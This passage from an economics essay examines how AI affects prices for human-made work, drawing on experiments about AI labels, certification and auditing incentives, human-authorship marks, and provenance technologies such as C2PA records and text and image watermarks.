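At that point buyers pay as much for checks as for the seller's profit, here 8 for each. The formula applies as long as *m* is below 1. If *k* is less than *r*(*cH* − *cL*), which is 4 here, catching every fake is cheapest.

If AI cuts the cost of a fake from 60 to 0, faking saves the seller 100 instead of 40, the best *m* rises to about 0.79, and the price rises to about 125. The increase is modest because the markup depends on a square root, and it cannot go much further because a fake cannot cost less than zero. The cost of checking, however, has no upper limit. If AI also makes fakes harder to recognise and *k* quadruples to 64, the lowest honest price is about 151.

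Open competition from AI is a bigger problem for the honest seller than the extra markup. Before AI, a buyer could choose between the genuine item at 116 and an openly inferior one at 60, so the genuine item had to be worth 56 more to them. Once AI supplies the alternative for almost nothing, the genuine item has to be worth about 125 more. Even free and perfect checks would reduce that difference only to 110, because the genuine item still costs 100 to make and the seller needs a profit of 10. Whether human work can survive at such prices depends mainly on how much more buyers will pay for it.

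### The provenance premium

Catalini and colleagues predict that proven origin will command a higher price. They write π = 1 for an output with credible evidence of where it came from and π = 0 for one without, and conclude that

*P*(π = 1) > *P*(π = 0)

A buyer of unproven work must either check it or accept the risk that it is bad. The buyer will pay for evidence that makes checking cheaper, up to the amount it saves. Catalini and colleagues expect sellers to charge for claims such as "human-made" and "human-approved", provided the claims are costly to fake.

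The inequality doesn't determine the size of the premium, which could vary widely. In the checking game with 5% fakes, fraud cost the average buyer 2 per purchase, so proof would be worth at most 2. In the illustration market that had tipped, unproven pictures sold for 40, while an illustrator who could prove that hers was human-made could charge up to 100, a premium of up to 60.

The premium may also go to work done by AI rather than people. For Catalini and colleagues, a result's provenance includes the AI model and version that produced it, the tools and data used, and the person who approved it. A hospital might pay extra for proof that a particular tested AI system had read a scan. Proof of human authorship raises the price only if buyers want human authorship. The economic model assumes that they do, but only evidence can establish it.

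### What people say and what they pay

To test how much a work's source matters to buyers, researchers usually keep the work the same and change only what people believe about its source, as *Know Your Author* (2026) explains. Comparing sales of human and AI work doesn't isolate this effect, because the works themselves also differ. The paper's experiment used two short pieces of fiction from one AI system, which were randomly described as human-written, described as AI-written or given no source.

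Participants in experiments of this type usually rate work higher when they believe a person made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written or helped write it, mainly because it seemed less authentic. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* describes six experiments with 2,965 people, who also estimated the monetary value of artworks. In its summary of that research, Columbia Business School suggests that human artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly separating their work from AI art. However, participants could say a painting was worth more without having to pay for it.

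Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured ratings and payments in the same experiment. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 people. Half of the readers believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew AI had. They stopped the story halfway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw set the price, and only readers who had offered at least that much could buy the ending, so nobody gained by misstating what it was worth to them.

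Readers who knew AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than readers who did not. But both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of only 0.2 cents, and the typing time they offered differed by 0.04 minutes. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.5 standard deviations but made no significant difference to payments.

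This is good evidence against a large premium but weaker evidence against a small one. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, the label's effect on ratings would have reduced offers by about 1.3 cents, too small a change for the experiment to rule out. Readers were also partway through the story, and wanting to know how it ends is different from choosing a book in a shop, where other people may see the choice and some buyers may want to show support for human authors.

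In the games experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, consumers paid to play a redesigned game instead of the plain version it came from. The experiment used no half-finished story and no false information about the author. In the part of the study where the same people designed and bought games, they offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for games by human designers. Games by professional creatives sold for more than those by amateurs but for less than the AI's. Disclosure made no clear difference to payments. Buyers who saw labels correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of games, so they had not simply overlooked the information.

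The designers had expected the opposite. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that their own game would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. A seller who sets prices by asking other creators what human work is worth could make the same mistake. Asking customers may not be much better, since nearly three quarters of respondents in *Struggle Premium* said they would pay more for human work.

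### When a label does lower demand

The results for music are more mixed. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024. In one, listeners rated electronic dance music, with or without vocals, just as highly when they knew it was AI-generated. The other included pop as well as dance music, and the researchers varied both whether a song was made by AI or a human and whether listeners knew. Listeners preferred the AI songs overall, but disclosure reduced how much they wanted to hear a song again and how much they would pay for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop.

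The experiment suggests that a seller should not apply a premium measured in one genre to another. Pop fans may care more about the singer as a person and dance music listeners mainly about how a track sounds, but the experiment does not establish this explanation.

Labelling an ad as AI-generated can cancel its advantage in quality. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field study by Lee and colleagues on Google's advertising network. Ads created entirely by AI had a 19% higher click-through rate than human-made ads, but AI edits of human designs brought no such gain. If the 31% fall from labelling applies to the same ads, a labelled AI ad would get about 18% fewer clicks than a human-made one (1.19 × 0.69 = 0.82). However, clicks don't measure purchases, and people may avoid a labelled ad because they distrust the advertiser rather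 than because they dislike the picture.

News readers seem to respond more to whether they think a picture is AI-generated than to whether it is. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photo or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter barely differed between the two groups. But demand was about 10 percentage points lower among readers who thought the image was AI-generated, even when it was a real photo. The researchers attribute this gap to the belief itself. Some of it could instead come from readers who already distrusted the outlet, who might both suspect its photos and refuse its newsletter.

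Honest sellers of human work can lose customers who wrongly suspect them of using AI, so proof of origin may be worth paying for even if it only restores the price to what it would have been without AI.

### Readers who prefer AI text until they know its source

Many people like AI work more when they do not know AI made it. The clearest case is a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, in which people read five AI-generated poems and five by human poets. Abel and Johnson quote its main finding, that readers rated the AI poems higher than the human ones but rated a poem lower when told it came from AI.

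Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 230 participants who rated each poem and then guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person had written it, whoever the real author was. The rating gap between poems they believed to be human and poems they believed to be AI-generated was about as large as the effect of naming the author. Readers without labels may therefore already give the human bonus to whichever poems they like, including those by AI, while an honest human poet whose work they like less gets neither a good rating nor the bonus.

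The same pattern appears in product advertisements and in campaigns such as one encouraging people to exercise. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) describes an experiment in which text by ChatGPT alone received the highest average satisfaction, closely followed by text that people and AI had produced together. According to MIT Sloan, participants who knew the source favoured human content but showed no aversion to AI content. The resulting paper takes its title, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, from this finding.

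Pricing depends on which of these reactions buyers have. If they value human work more and are neutral about the rest, human authors gain by proving that they are human, and AI sellers have little reason to hide their use of AI. If buyers value work less when they know it is AI-generated, as in the creative writing and pop music experiments, AI sellers gain by not disclosing it. Both results may be right for their own type of content, since the advertising texts were persuasive or practical and the other works were artistic.

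### Dislike of AI or doubt about quality

Buyers may avoid AI work because they object to how it was made or because they expect it to be bad. Their reason affects how long a premium for human work will last, since better AI models can remove doubts about quality but not objections to the use of AI.

The marketplace CGTrader sells 3D models to game designers, architects and film-makers. AI-generated models made up 17.6% of its uploads in the year to May 2026, but 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue, according to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026). These shares imply that the average AI-generated model sold for about 42% of the average price of other models.

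In a survey of CGTrader's buyers, 20% had tried AI-generated 3D models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only after heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, also attributed buyers' reluctance to quality, telling Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* that customers want high quality and do not hate AI. This explanation is plausible because a badly made model fails in obvious ways. A file for 3D printing, for example, must describe a closed shape at the right scale or the print will not work.

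However, the gap between uploads and purchases exaggerates how unpopular AI-generated models are. Buyers choose from the site's whole catalogue of more than two million models, while uploads include only new ones. CGTrader had accepted AI-generated models for only about a year, so they must have been a much smaller share of the catalogue than of uploads. Their share of purchases also rose from about 1% to 3.5% during the year. If quality is the obstacle, that share should keep rising as AI-generated models improve, and human designers cannot count on today's price difference.

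Many customers in other markets already pay for AI work. On Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, about one in five games released in 2025 disclosed the use of generative AI. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites an estimate of $660 million in combined gross revenue for games with such disclosures. Developers report their own AI use and Steam loosely enforces the disclosure rule, so the true numbers are probably higher. Reviews of the games with disclosures were 11.9 percentage points less positive than those of a comparison group. But the paper warns against attributing the gap to AI or the label, because the comparison games were unusually well liked, with a median of 97.8% positive reviews.

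Rogelberg also mentions a 2025 Stanford study of an online image marketplace, where buyers moved towards AI-generated pictures once they were available. In *The Creativity of AI*, researchers commissioned drawings, logos and watercolour landscapes from artists, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce versions of them, and asked people to bid for the pictures. Participants rated the AI drawings as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes. These results come from comparing different pictures, so they measure how much people like AI's output, not how they react to a label. They suggest that any premium for human pictures has to outweigh a preference for the AI ones.

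Art openly made with AI can still sell for a high price at the top of the art market. Christie's *Augmented Intelligence* (2025), an auction of AI art, raised $728,784. An animation by the well-known digital artist Refik Anadol sold for $277,200, or 38% of the total. AFP's *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses* (2025) reports that 14 of the 34 lots attracted no qualifying bid or sold for less than the auction house's minimum estimate. One auction proves little, but the results fit the idea that collectors pay more for a particular artist's name than for work by hand. If so, an artist needs to prove that a work is hers, but perhaps not that she made it without AI.

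### What buyers infer when they cannot inspect the product

Doubt about quality should matter most when buyers pay before the product exists. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, backers give money to projects that may never deliver. In August 2023, the site began requiring creators to explain how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared AI projects with other projects before and after the change. They estimate that mandatory disclosure reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. These figures suggest that the average backer also gave roughly a fifth less.

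This is the largest effect on real payments among these studies. It comes from a policy change, not random assignment, so part of it could reflect other events that turned backers against AI projects at the same time. Wang and Liang also identified AI projects by keywords in project descriptions, which may have misclassified some projects.

Their four follow-up experiments suggest why backers held back. Heavier use of AI made creators seem less competent, and backers worried about "AI washing", meaning deceptive claims about AI. Specific and credible explanations reduced the damage, while very enthusiastic ones increased it. Backers seem to have used the label to judge whether the creator could deliver.

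A creator can respond by giving details, but the price difference also gives them a reason to say nothing. Suppose a project would raise 10,000 without disclosure and 6,020 with it, and that the site cancels the project and returns all the money if it discovers hidden AI use. Hiding the AI use then raises more on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 39.8%. Discovery depends on somebody checking, and a higher price for honest work would not change this calculation for a creator who plans only one campaign, because they have no future sales to lose.

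## Choosing a certifier and keeping it honest

Certification is a third party's statement that a good has a claimed quality. It lets thousands of buyers share the cost of one check, and it can give even a one-time seller something to lose, such as the right to use a mark or a sum of money under a contract. But buyers can rarely tell whether the certifier did the check, so the certificate is itself a credence good. Anyone who designs or picks a scheme has to decide what to certify, who pays, how often to check, how much to tell buyers and what to do about cheating.

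### Certifying the item, the process or the maker

Examining the finished item works best when the quality can be detected in it. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, describe how independent firms test new car parts for function, failure rate and safety before production starts. A part that fails later exposes a careless tester, which gives testers a reason to be honest. It also matters where testers get their samples. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, used to order the products it tested from the manufacturers, but now buys them from shops because it found that manufacturers were tampering with the test items.

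If the item carries no reliable trace of how it was made, the certifier has to examine the seller's process, as organic certifiers do when they inspect farms and their records. But certifying a farm doesn't prove that a particular truckload of grain came from it.

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer in Missouri, used this gap from 2010 to 2017. He held organic certification but sold ordinary grain as organic. US prosecutors put his sales at more than $142 million and said the vast majority of the grain was not organic. In 2019 a federal court sentenced him to over ten years in prison. An inspector who walks the fields once a year can miss such a fraud because the fields themselves may meet the rules. Comparing sales with harvests reveals more, because 1,000 acres that yield 120 bushels each cannot supply 500,000 bushels. Since 2024, US rules have required organic certifiers to make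 such comparisons and to carry out some unannounced inspections.

Certifying the maker is cheapest, since one check of a person or company can cover everything they sell afterwards, but it gives buyers the least information about any one item. For example, a novelist who wrote her first three books alone may use AI for the fourth.

### Who should pay for the certificate

Stahl and Strausz compare a market where sellers can buy a certificate with one where buyers can. In the earlier illustration market, human-made pictures are worth 100 and cost 70 to make, while AI-made ones are worth 40. Suppose one picture in five is human-made. For simplicity, suppose also that AI pictures cost nothing to make and that the certifier's checks are free and always right.

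If sellers pay, the certifier can charge 30. An illustrator who has her picture certified sells it for 100 and just covers her costs. AI sellers do not apply, because the check would expose them. Buyers therefore pay 40 for any picture without a certificate, correctly inferring that it is AI-generated although nobody has checked it.

If buyers pay the certifier, they have to decide which claims to check. Illustrators ask 70 for a picture, and so do a quarter of the AI sellers, so half of the pictures at that price are fake. A check costs 15, and buyers check three in seven of these pictures and buy the rest unchecked. The certifier earns about 2.60 per picture on the market, compared with 6 when sellers pay. Buyers pay the most for a check when they are most unsure, so the certifier sets the fee that leaves them as unsure as possible.

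This is a strong argument for charging sellers, but it has two limits. Buyer-funded testing can be better if a subsidy keeps its price below cost, which may be true of consumer organisations partly funded by grants and donations. The model also assumes that the certifier is honest. Credit rating agencies mostly charged investors until the 1970s and have since charged the companies whose debt they rate, which many people criticised after the 2008 financial crisis. Stahl and Strausz reply that charging investors again makes sense only if corruption is much worse when the rated company pays. Their theory can't determine how much worse it is, but an experiment in India gives some idea.

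### What happened when auditors stopped working for the plants they audited

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

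Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
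- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors most often reported readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

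| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

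Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audit. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

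Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Two years may also be too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding.

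The system could suit other goods whose quality a second inspector can measure, as the engineers in Gujarat could by going back to the same chimney. A second inspector checking whether a human wrote a chapter would have nothing to measure. They would have to rely on drafts, notes or witnesses, and might often reach no firm conclusion.

### How often to check

Re-checking a fifth of the work can be enough when the same people do it repeatedly. If each of an auditor's ten audits has a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that none is re-checked is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Under the new rules in Gujarat, the re-checks also determined the auditor's pay for all the audits. Dropping from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter would cost an auditor with ten plants 175,000 rupees.

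A certifier can do the same by withdrawing all of a seller's marks when one item fails. This makes rare checks effective against a publisher with a hundred certified titles, but not against someone with a single book to sell. The certifier has to check such sellers more often or impose a larger penalty.

Whether inspections are unannounced matters as well as how often they happen. Plants in Gujarat arranged the auditors' ordinary visits in advance, so a manager could turn on the pollution controls for the day.

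### How much a certificate should reveal

A certifier with no competitors may prefer to tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that such a certifier can profit most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the goods cost nothing to make, and buyers pay what they expect an item to be worth. A certifier that reveals exact quality earns the most by charging 25. Sellers with quality above 50 pay for the certificate, and the others sell without one for 25, their average value. Half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.50 across all sellers.

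If the certifier instead gives the same certificate to every seller who pays, it can charge almost 50. Buyers assume anything without a certificate is worthless, so every seller has to buy one. Buyers then learn nothing from the certificate, and the certifier captures nearly all of the market's value.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know about quality. Stahl and Strausz add that an empty certificate is most profitable only if all the goods would sell without certification. In the illustration market, the average picture is worth 52 and illustrators need 70, so an empty certificate would not keep them in business. The certifier would lose the 30 that each illustrator could have paid for a real certificate.

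*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who choose how good to make their products. Adding a certifier raises quality, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves.

Certifiers can also have honest reasons to issue vague certificates. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide gives its expected energy cost. A manufacturer with a middling product may avoid a voluntary test that would publish a score of 60 out of 100, but apply for one that would report only a pass. The public can learn more from the cruder label because more products carry it. Asseyer and Weksler find that making the test itself less precise can also leave the market better informed, because more sellers take it.

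Certification can also make the market for uncertified goods collapse, as Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show. Suppose 55 of 100 pictures are human-made, and uncertified pictures sell for 73, which is enough for illustrators to stay in business. If the makers of 15 human-made pictures get a certificate, AI's share of the remaining pictures rises from 45% to 53% and their price falls to about 68. Illustrators who cannot get a certificate then have to leave the market, although their work has not changed. Schemes that exclude some honest sellers, for example by admitting only members of an association, could have this effect if many buyers came to rely on them.

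### The test a mark must pass

An author who plans to sell a book under a human-made mark can write it herself or have AI write it. The mark brings her a premium *b* and costs a fee *f* either way. Writing the book costs her *cH*, faking it costs *cL*, and a faker has a chance *m* of having to pay a penalty *F*. Compared with selling an unmarked book, before the cost of producing it, she gets:

- *b* − *f* − *cH* if she writes it
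- *b* − *f* − *cL* − *mF* if she fakes it

The premium and the fee appear in both lines, so they cancel out. Writing the book is at least as profitable if

*m* × *F* ≥ *cH* − *cL*

If AI saves her $2,000 and the chance of being caught is 1%, the penalty must be at least $200,000.

| Chance of catching a fake | Smallest penalty that deters a saving of $2,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 |
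| 20% | $10,000 |
| 50% | $4,000 |

For a company that produces only AI books, the alternative to using the mark dishonestly is to sell the same book without it, so the company is deterred only if *mF* is at least *b* − *f*. With a premium of $3,000, a fee of $10 and a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $299,000. Raising the fee to $1,000 would lower that to $200,000, but at any higher fee honest authors would lose money by using the mark. A fee that honest and dishonest sellers both pay can't separate them, but it can fund checks. If reviewing a manuscript's history cost $200, a fee of $10 would cover a review of one title in 20.

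A $200,000 penalty also does little to deter someone who has no assets or uses a false name. A refundable deposit avoids this problem but shuts out honest authors who cannot afford it. If the certifier wrongly punishes a share *e* of honest authors, the condition becomes (*m* − *e*) × *F* ≥ *cH* − *cL*. With *m* at 1% and *e* at 0.5%, the penalty must double to $400,000, and honest authors lose an average of $2,000 each.

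### Marks for human-made work

The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, introduced its Human Authored mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. The mark is free for members and costs non-members $10 a title. Authors sign a licence agreement stating that people wrote the text, apart from minor amounts such as changes made by a grammar checker. They may use AI for research, brainstorming and outlines. By the time of the wider launch, members had put the mark on thousands of books.

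The Authors Guild checks the author's identity but not how she wrote the book. It normally limits authors to ten titles a year and lists each certified title in a public database. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, the Guild knows of no reliable test for AI text and may adopt one if one appears. Until then, it relies on its own monitoring and on reports from authors and readers. A false declaration breaches the contract and infringes the trademark, and the Guild warns that authors who make one could have to pay significant damages.

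Whether this passes the test depends on the author. A well-known novelist who saves $2,000 by cheating risks her publishing contracts as well as a lawsuit. *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026) reports that a Quebec publisher cut ties with a first-time novelist accused of using AI. An anonymous seller of quick guidebooks has much less to lose. The identity check and the title limit make it harder for him to cheat on a large scale, but neither raises the chance of catching him on any one title. The Guild also expects enforcement costs to reach six figures easily. A case costing $100,000 would use up the fees from 10,000 non-member titles.

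The UK's Society of Authors runs a sister scheme that also relies on a signed declaration. The Writers' Union of Canada launched a third in November 2026. According to the union's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the scheme is open only to members, and only for books by a single author published since 2020. The union does not advise authors on whether a particular book qualifies, so they must decide for themselves before making a legal declaration. Almost 3,000 members can apply, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). One of the scheme's organisers reported in The Book (and Bird) Room newsletter's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that the union had registered close to 100 authors by the morning after the launch.

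Books By People, a British company that works with publishers, checks how a book was written. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI world* describes a short review of the author's account of writing the book, the history of the manuscript and a "signature analysis". This should give it a better chance of catching a fake than a declaration alone, but how much better is uncertain, because an AI system can also write plausible early drafts and a reviewer with little time may not notice. Publishers join as members, so the company depends on the firms whose books it judges, as auditors in Gujarat did under the old rules.

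Made by Humans, a tool from the British journalism trade publication Press Gazette, checks the finished item. It runs AI detectors on text, images, audio and video before publication and warns the editor (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). Press Gazette set it up with Flip-Pay, the company that supplies its paywall, after exposing fake experts and an invented freelance reporter whose AI-written articles had reached print. Press Gazette's survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists suggests there is demand for such a tool, as 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use.

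In November 2026 Press Gazette said it was believed to be the first news outlet independently verified as human-made. "Independently" overstates the case, because Press Gazette owns half of the joint venture behind the tool. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*, adds that editors can override a warning after reviewing the material, and that the announcement gave no error rates and mentioned no outside audit. The system keeps a record of every check, which an outside auditor could use. It also offers a separate badge for articles written with AI's help, a finer distinction than the book marks make.

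| Scheme | What it checks | Take-up | Main cost to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Identity and a signed declaration | Thousands of books | Damages, loss of the mark |
| Society of Authors | A signed declaration | Unclear | Legal action over a false declaration |
| The Writers' Union of Canada | Membership and a signed declaration | Close to 100 authors by the next morning | Legal action over a false declaration |
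| Books By People | Writing process and manuscript history | Unclear | Loss of certification |
| Press Gazette | The finished article or image, with detectors and an editor | One outlet, with others running trials | Rejection before publication |

No misuse of any of these marks seems to have become public. This is weak evidence that their users are honest, because a scheme that does not examine books will seldom find one that is falsely marked.

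### What a signed promise is worth

The organisers of the declaration schemes think critics are wrong to ask for proof. The Guild points out that every author who signs a publishing contract guarantees that the work is original, and that publishers rely on this guarantee without checking it first. It argues that nobody calls those contracts an honour system, because breaking them has legal consequences. The Book (and Bird) Room goes further and describes the mark as a promise to the reader rather than proof. Its author has years of drafts that could support his own declaration, but he objects to a culture in which writers must prove that they are human.

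The argument has some force. A signature ties an exact claim to a real person, who is then easier to punish if evidence against her turns up later. In a lawsuit, a court can also order her to hand over drafts and messages that readers could not demand. And some people will not sign a false statement even when they would gain by lying, just as some sellers in the laboratory stayed honest without any rules.

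But the comparison with publishing contracts is weaker than it looks, because a publisher usually deals with the author for months, sees revisions and can withhold payment, while a reader sees only the finished book. The declaration raises the penalty for cheating but does little to raise the chance of discovery, so it protects buyers least from sellers who have no reputation or assets to lose. Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure, so that the promise is made to someone who can question it.

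The declaration schemes could adapt Gujarat's approach by paying outside reviewers from a common fund to examine the drafts behind a random 5% of new titles. If an author could not support her claim, the scheme would withdraw all her marks. If the reviewers caught every fake they examined, the penalty needed to deter a false claim that saves an author $2,000 would fall from $200,000 to $40,000. If they caught half, it would be $80,000, which is still far more than most books earn.

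## Proving where content came from: signed records, watermarks and detectors

Technology offers three cheaper ways to check who made something than searching for drafts and witnesses. A signed record is a statement, attached to a file, of who made the file and how. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company puts into its system's output. A detector checks unmarked content for signs of AI. All three give quick results, but the results mean different things, and finding no record, watermark or sign of AI never proves that a person made the content.

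### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project with over 300 members. Apps show these records to users as Content Credentials. For a news photo, the process works roughly like this:

1. The camera writes down statements about the photo, called assertions. One of them has to list actions, such as "created" or "edited".
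2. It runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single pixel produces a different code. This hash is also a compulsory assertion, because it ties the record to one exact file.
3. It joins the assertions together in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
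4. It attaches a certificate, in which an approved authority confirms whose key it is. Websites prove their identity to browsers in the same way.
5. A trusted outside service can add the time, which shows that the photo and its record existed at that moment.

A program that displays the photo computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. If someone has changed the photo without updating the record, the hashes differ and the check fails. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new record and keeps the earlier one as an "ingredient". An instruction typed into an image generator can be an ingredient too.

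A valid record proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the photo shows what its caption claims. C2PA (2025) states that its credentials do not indicate whether the recorded information is true. The signer could be mistaken or dishonest, or could have lost control of the key. C2PA tries to limit the risk of losing control of the key by including the signing product's security level in certificates, but buyers then depend on another certifier they cannot check.

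A missing record proves almost nothing, because many genuine files never had one and others lose theirs before they reach the viewer. Social media platforms often change a picture's size or quality, which breaks its link to the record. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or damage records, though it gives no figure for how often. Its remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it through a watermark or a fingerprint, a code that stays similar when a picture changes slightly. A fingerprint can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

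Text is harder still because plain text has nowhere to store a record. The record has to sit in a separate file, and somebody who copies a paragraph leaves that file behind.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying. AI models write one token at a time, and often several tokens would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which one the model picks. A watermark replaces that number with one that depends on a secret key.

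The version that Google uses for its Gemini models, SynthID-Text, holds a small tournament for every token. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the steps:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can compute again.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
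3. The model draws candidates with its usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance settles ties. The final winner becomes the next token.

To read the watermark, a detector with the key works out the same scores for a finished text and averages them over all *T* tokens and *m* rounds:

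score = (sum of all the 0s and 1s) / (*m* × *T*)

Ordinary text scores about one half, while watermarked text tends to score higher. Google ran a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that users rated watermarked answers no worse than unwatermarked ones.

Watermarks are easier to detect reliably in longer texts, because a few matches with the key can be luck. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a paragraph with eight places where another word would have fitted. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight choices match the key, compared with four in ordinary text. If each choice in ordinary text had a 50% chance of matching, seven or more would still match about 3.5% of the time. With 80 places, 70 or more would match less than once in 100 billion texts.

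A text watermark also depends on freedom of wording. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark key can't affect the choice of word. Computer code and lightly proofread text carry little watermark signal for the same reason.

OpenAI tested its own watermarking method, textGrain, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

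A positive watermark test means that a particular company's AI probably handled the text at some point. Anthropic points out that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the mark, because Claude chose every word. If a novelist wrote a book in Portuguese and had Claude translate it into English, the translation would test positive, although the story is entirely hers.

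A negative result does not indicate that a human wrote the text. The text might be too short or too heavily rewritten, or it might come from another company's AI, which uses a different key or no watermark.

Readers also cannot run the test themselves. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that only the company with the key can look for its mark, so nobody can confirm the result independently. At launch in October 2026, OpenAI let only approved researchers and expert organisations use its detector. Anthropic promised a detection service in August but had published no error rates when The Next Web (2026) examined its plans. Text watermarks have so far done little to make it easier for an ordinary book buyer to check where a text came from.

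### Watermarks in images

Images have far more room for a hidden signal. Google's SynthID-Image uses two neural networks. The first adds a pattern to a finished AI-generated picture by changing its pixels by amounts too small to see. The second checks for that pattern and produces a score. Google compares the score with scores from pictures known to be marked or unmarked, and the system can withhold an answer when the result is unclear. The mark can also carry a short message that helps trace the picture's origin.

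*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 pictures and 30 types of everyday change to test the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners, with the false alarm rate set at 0.1%.

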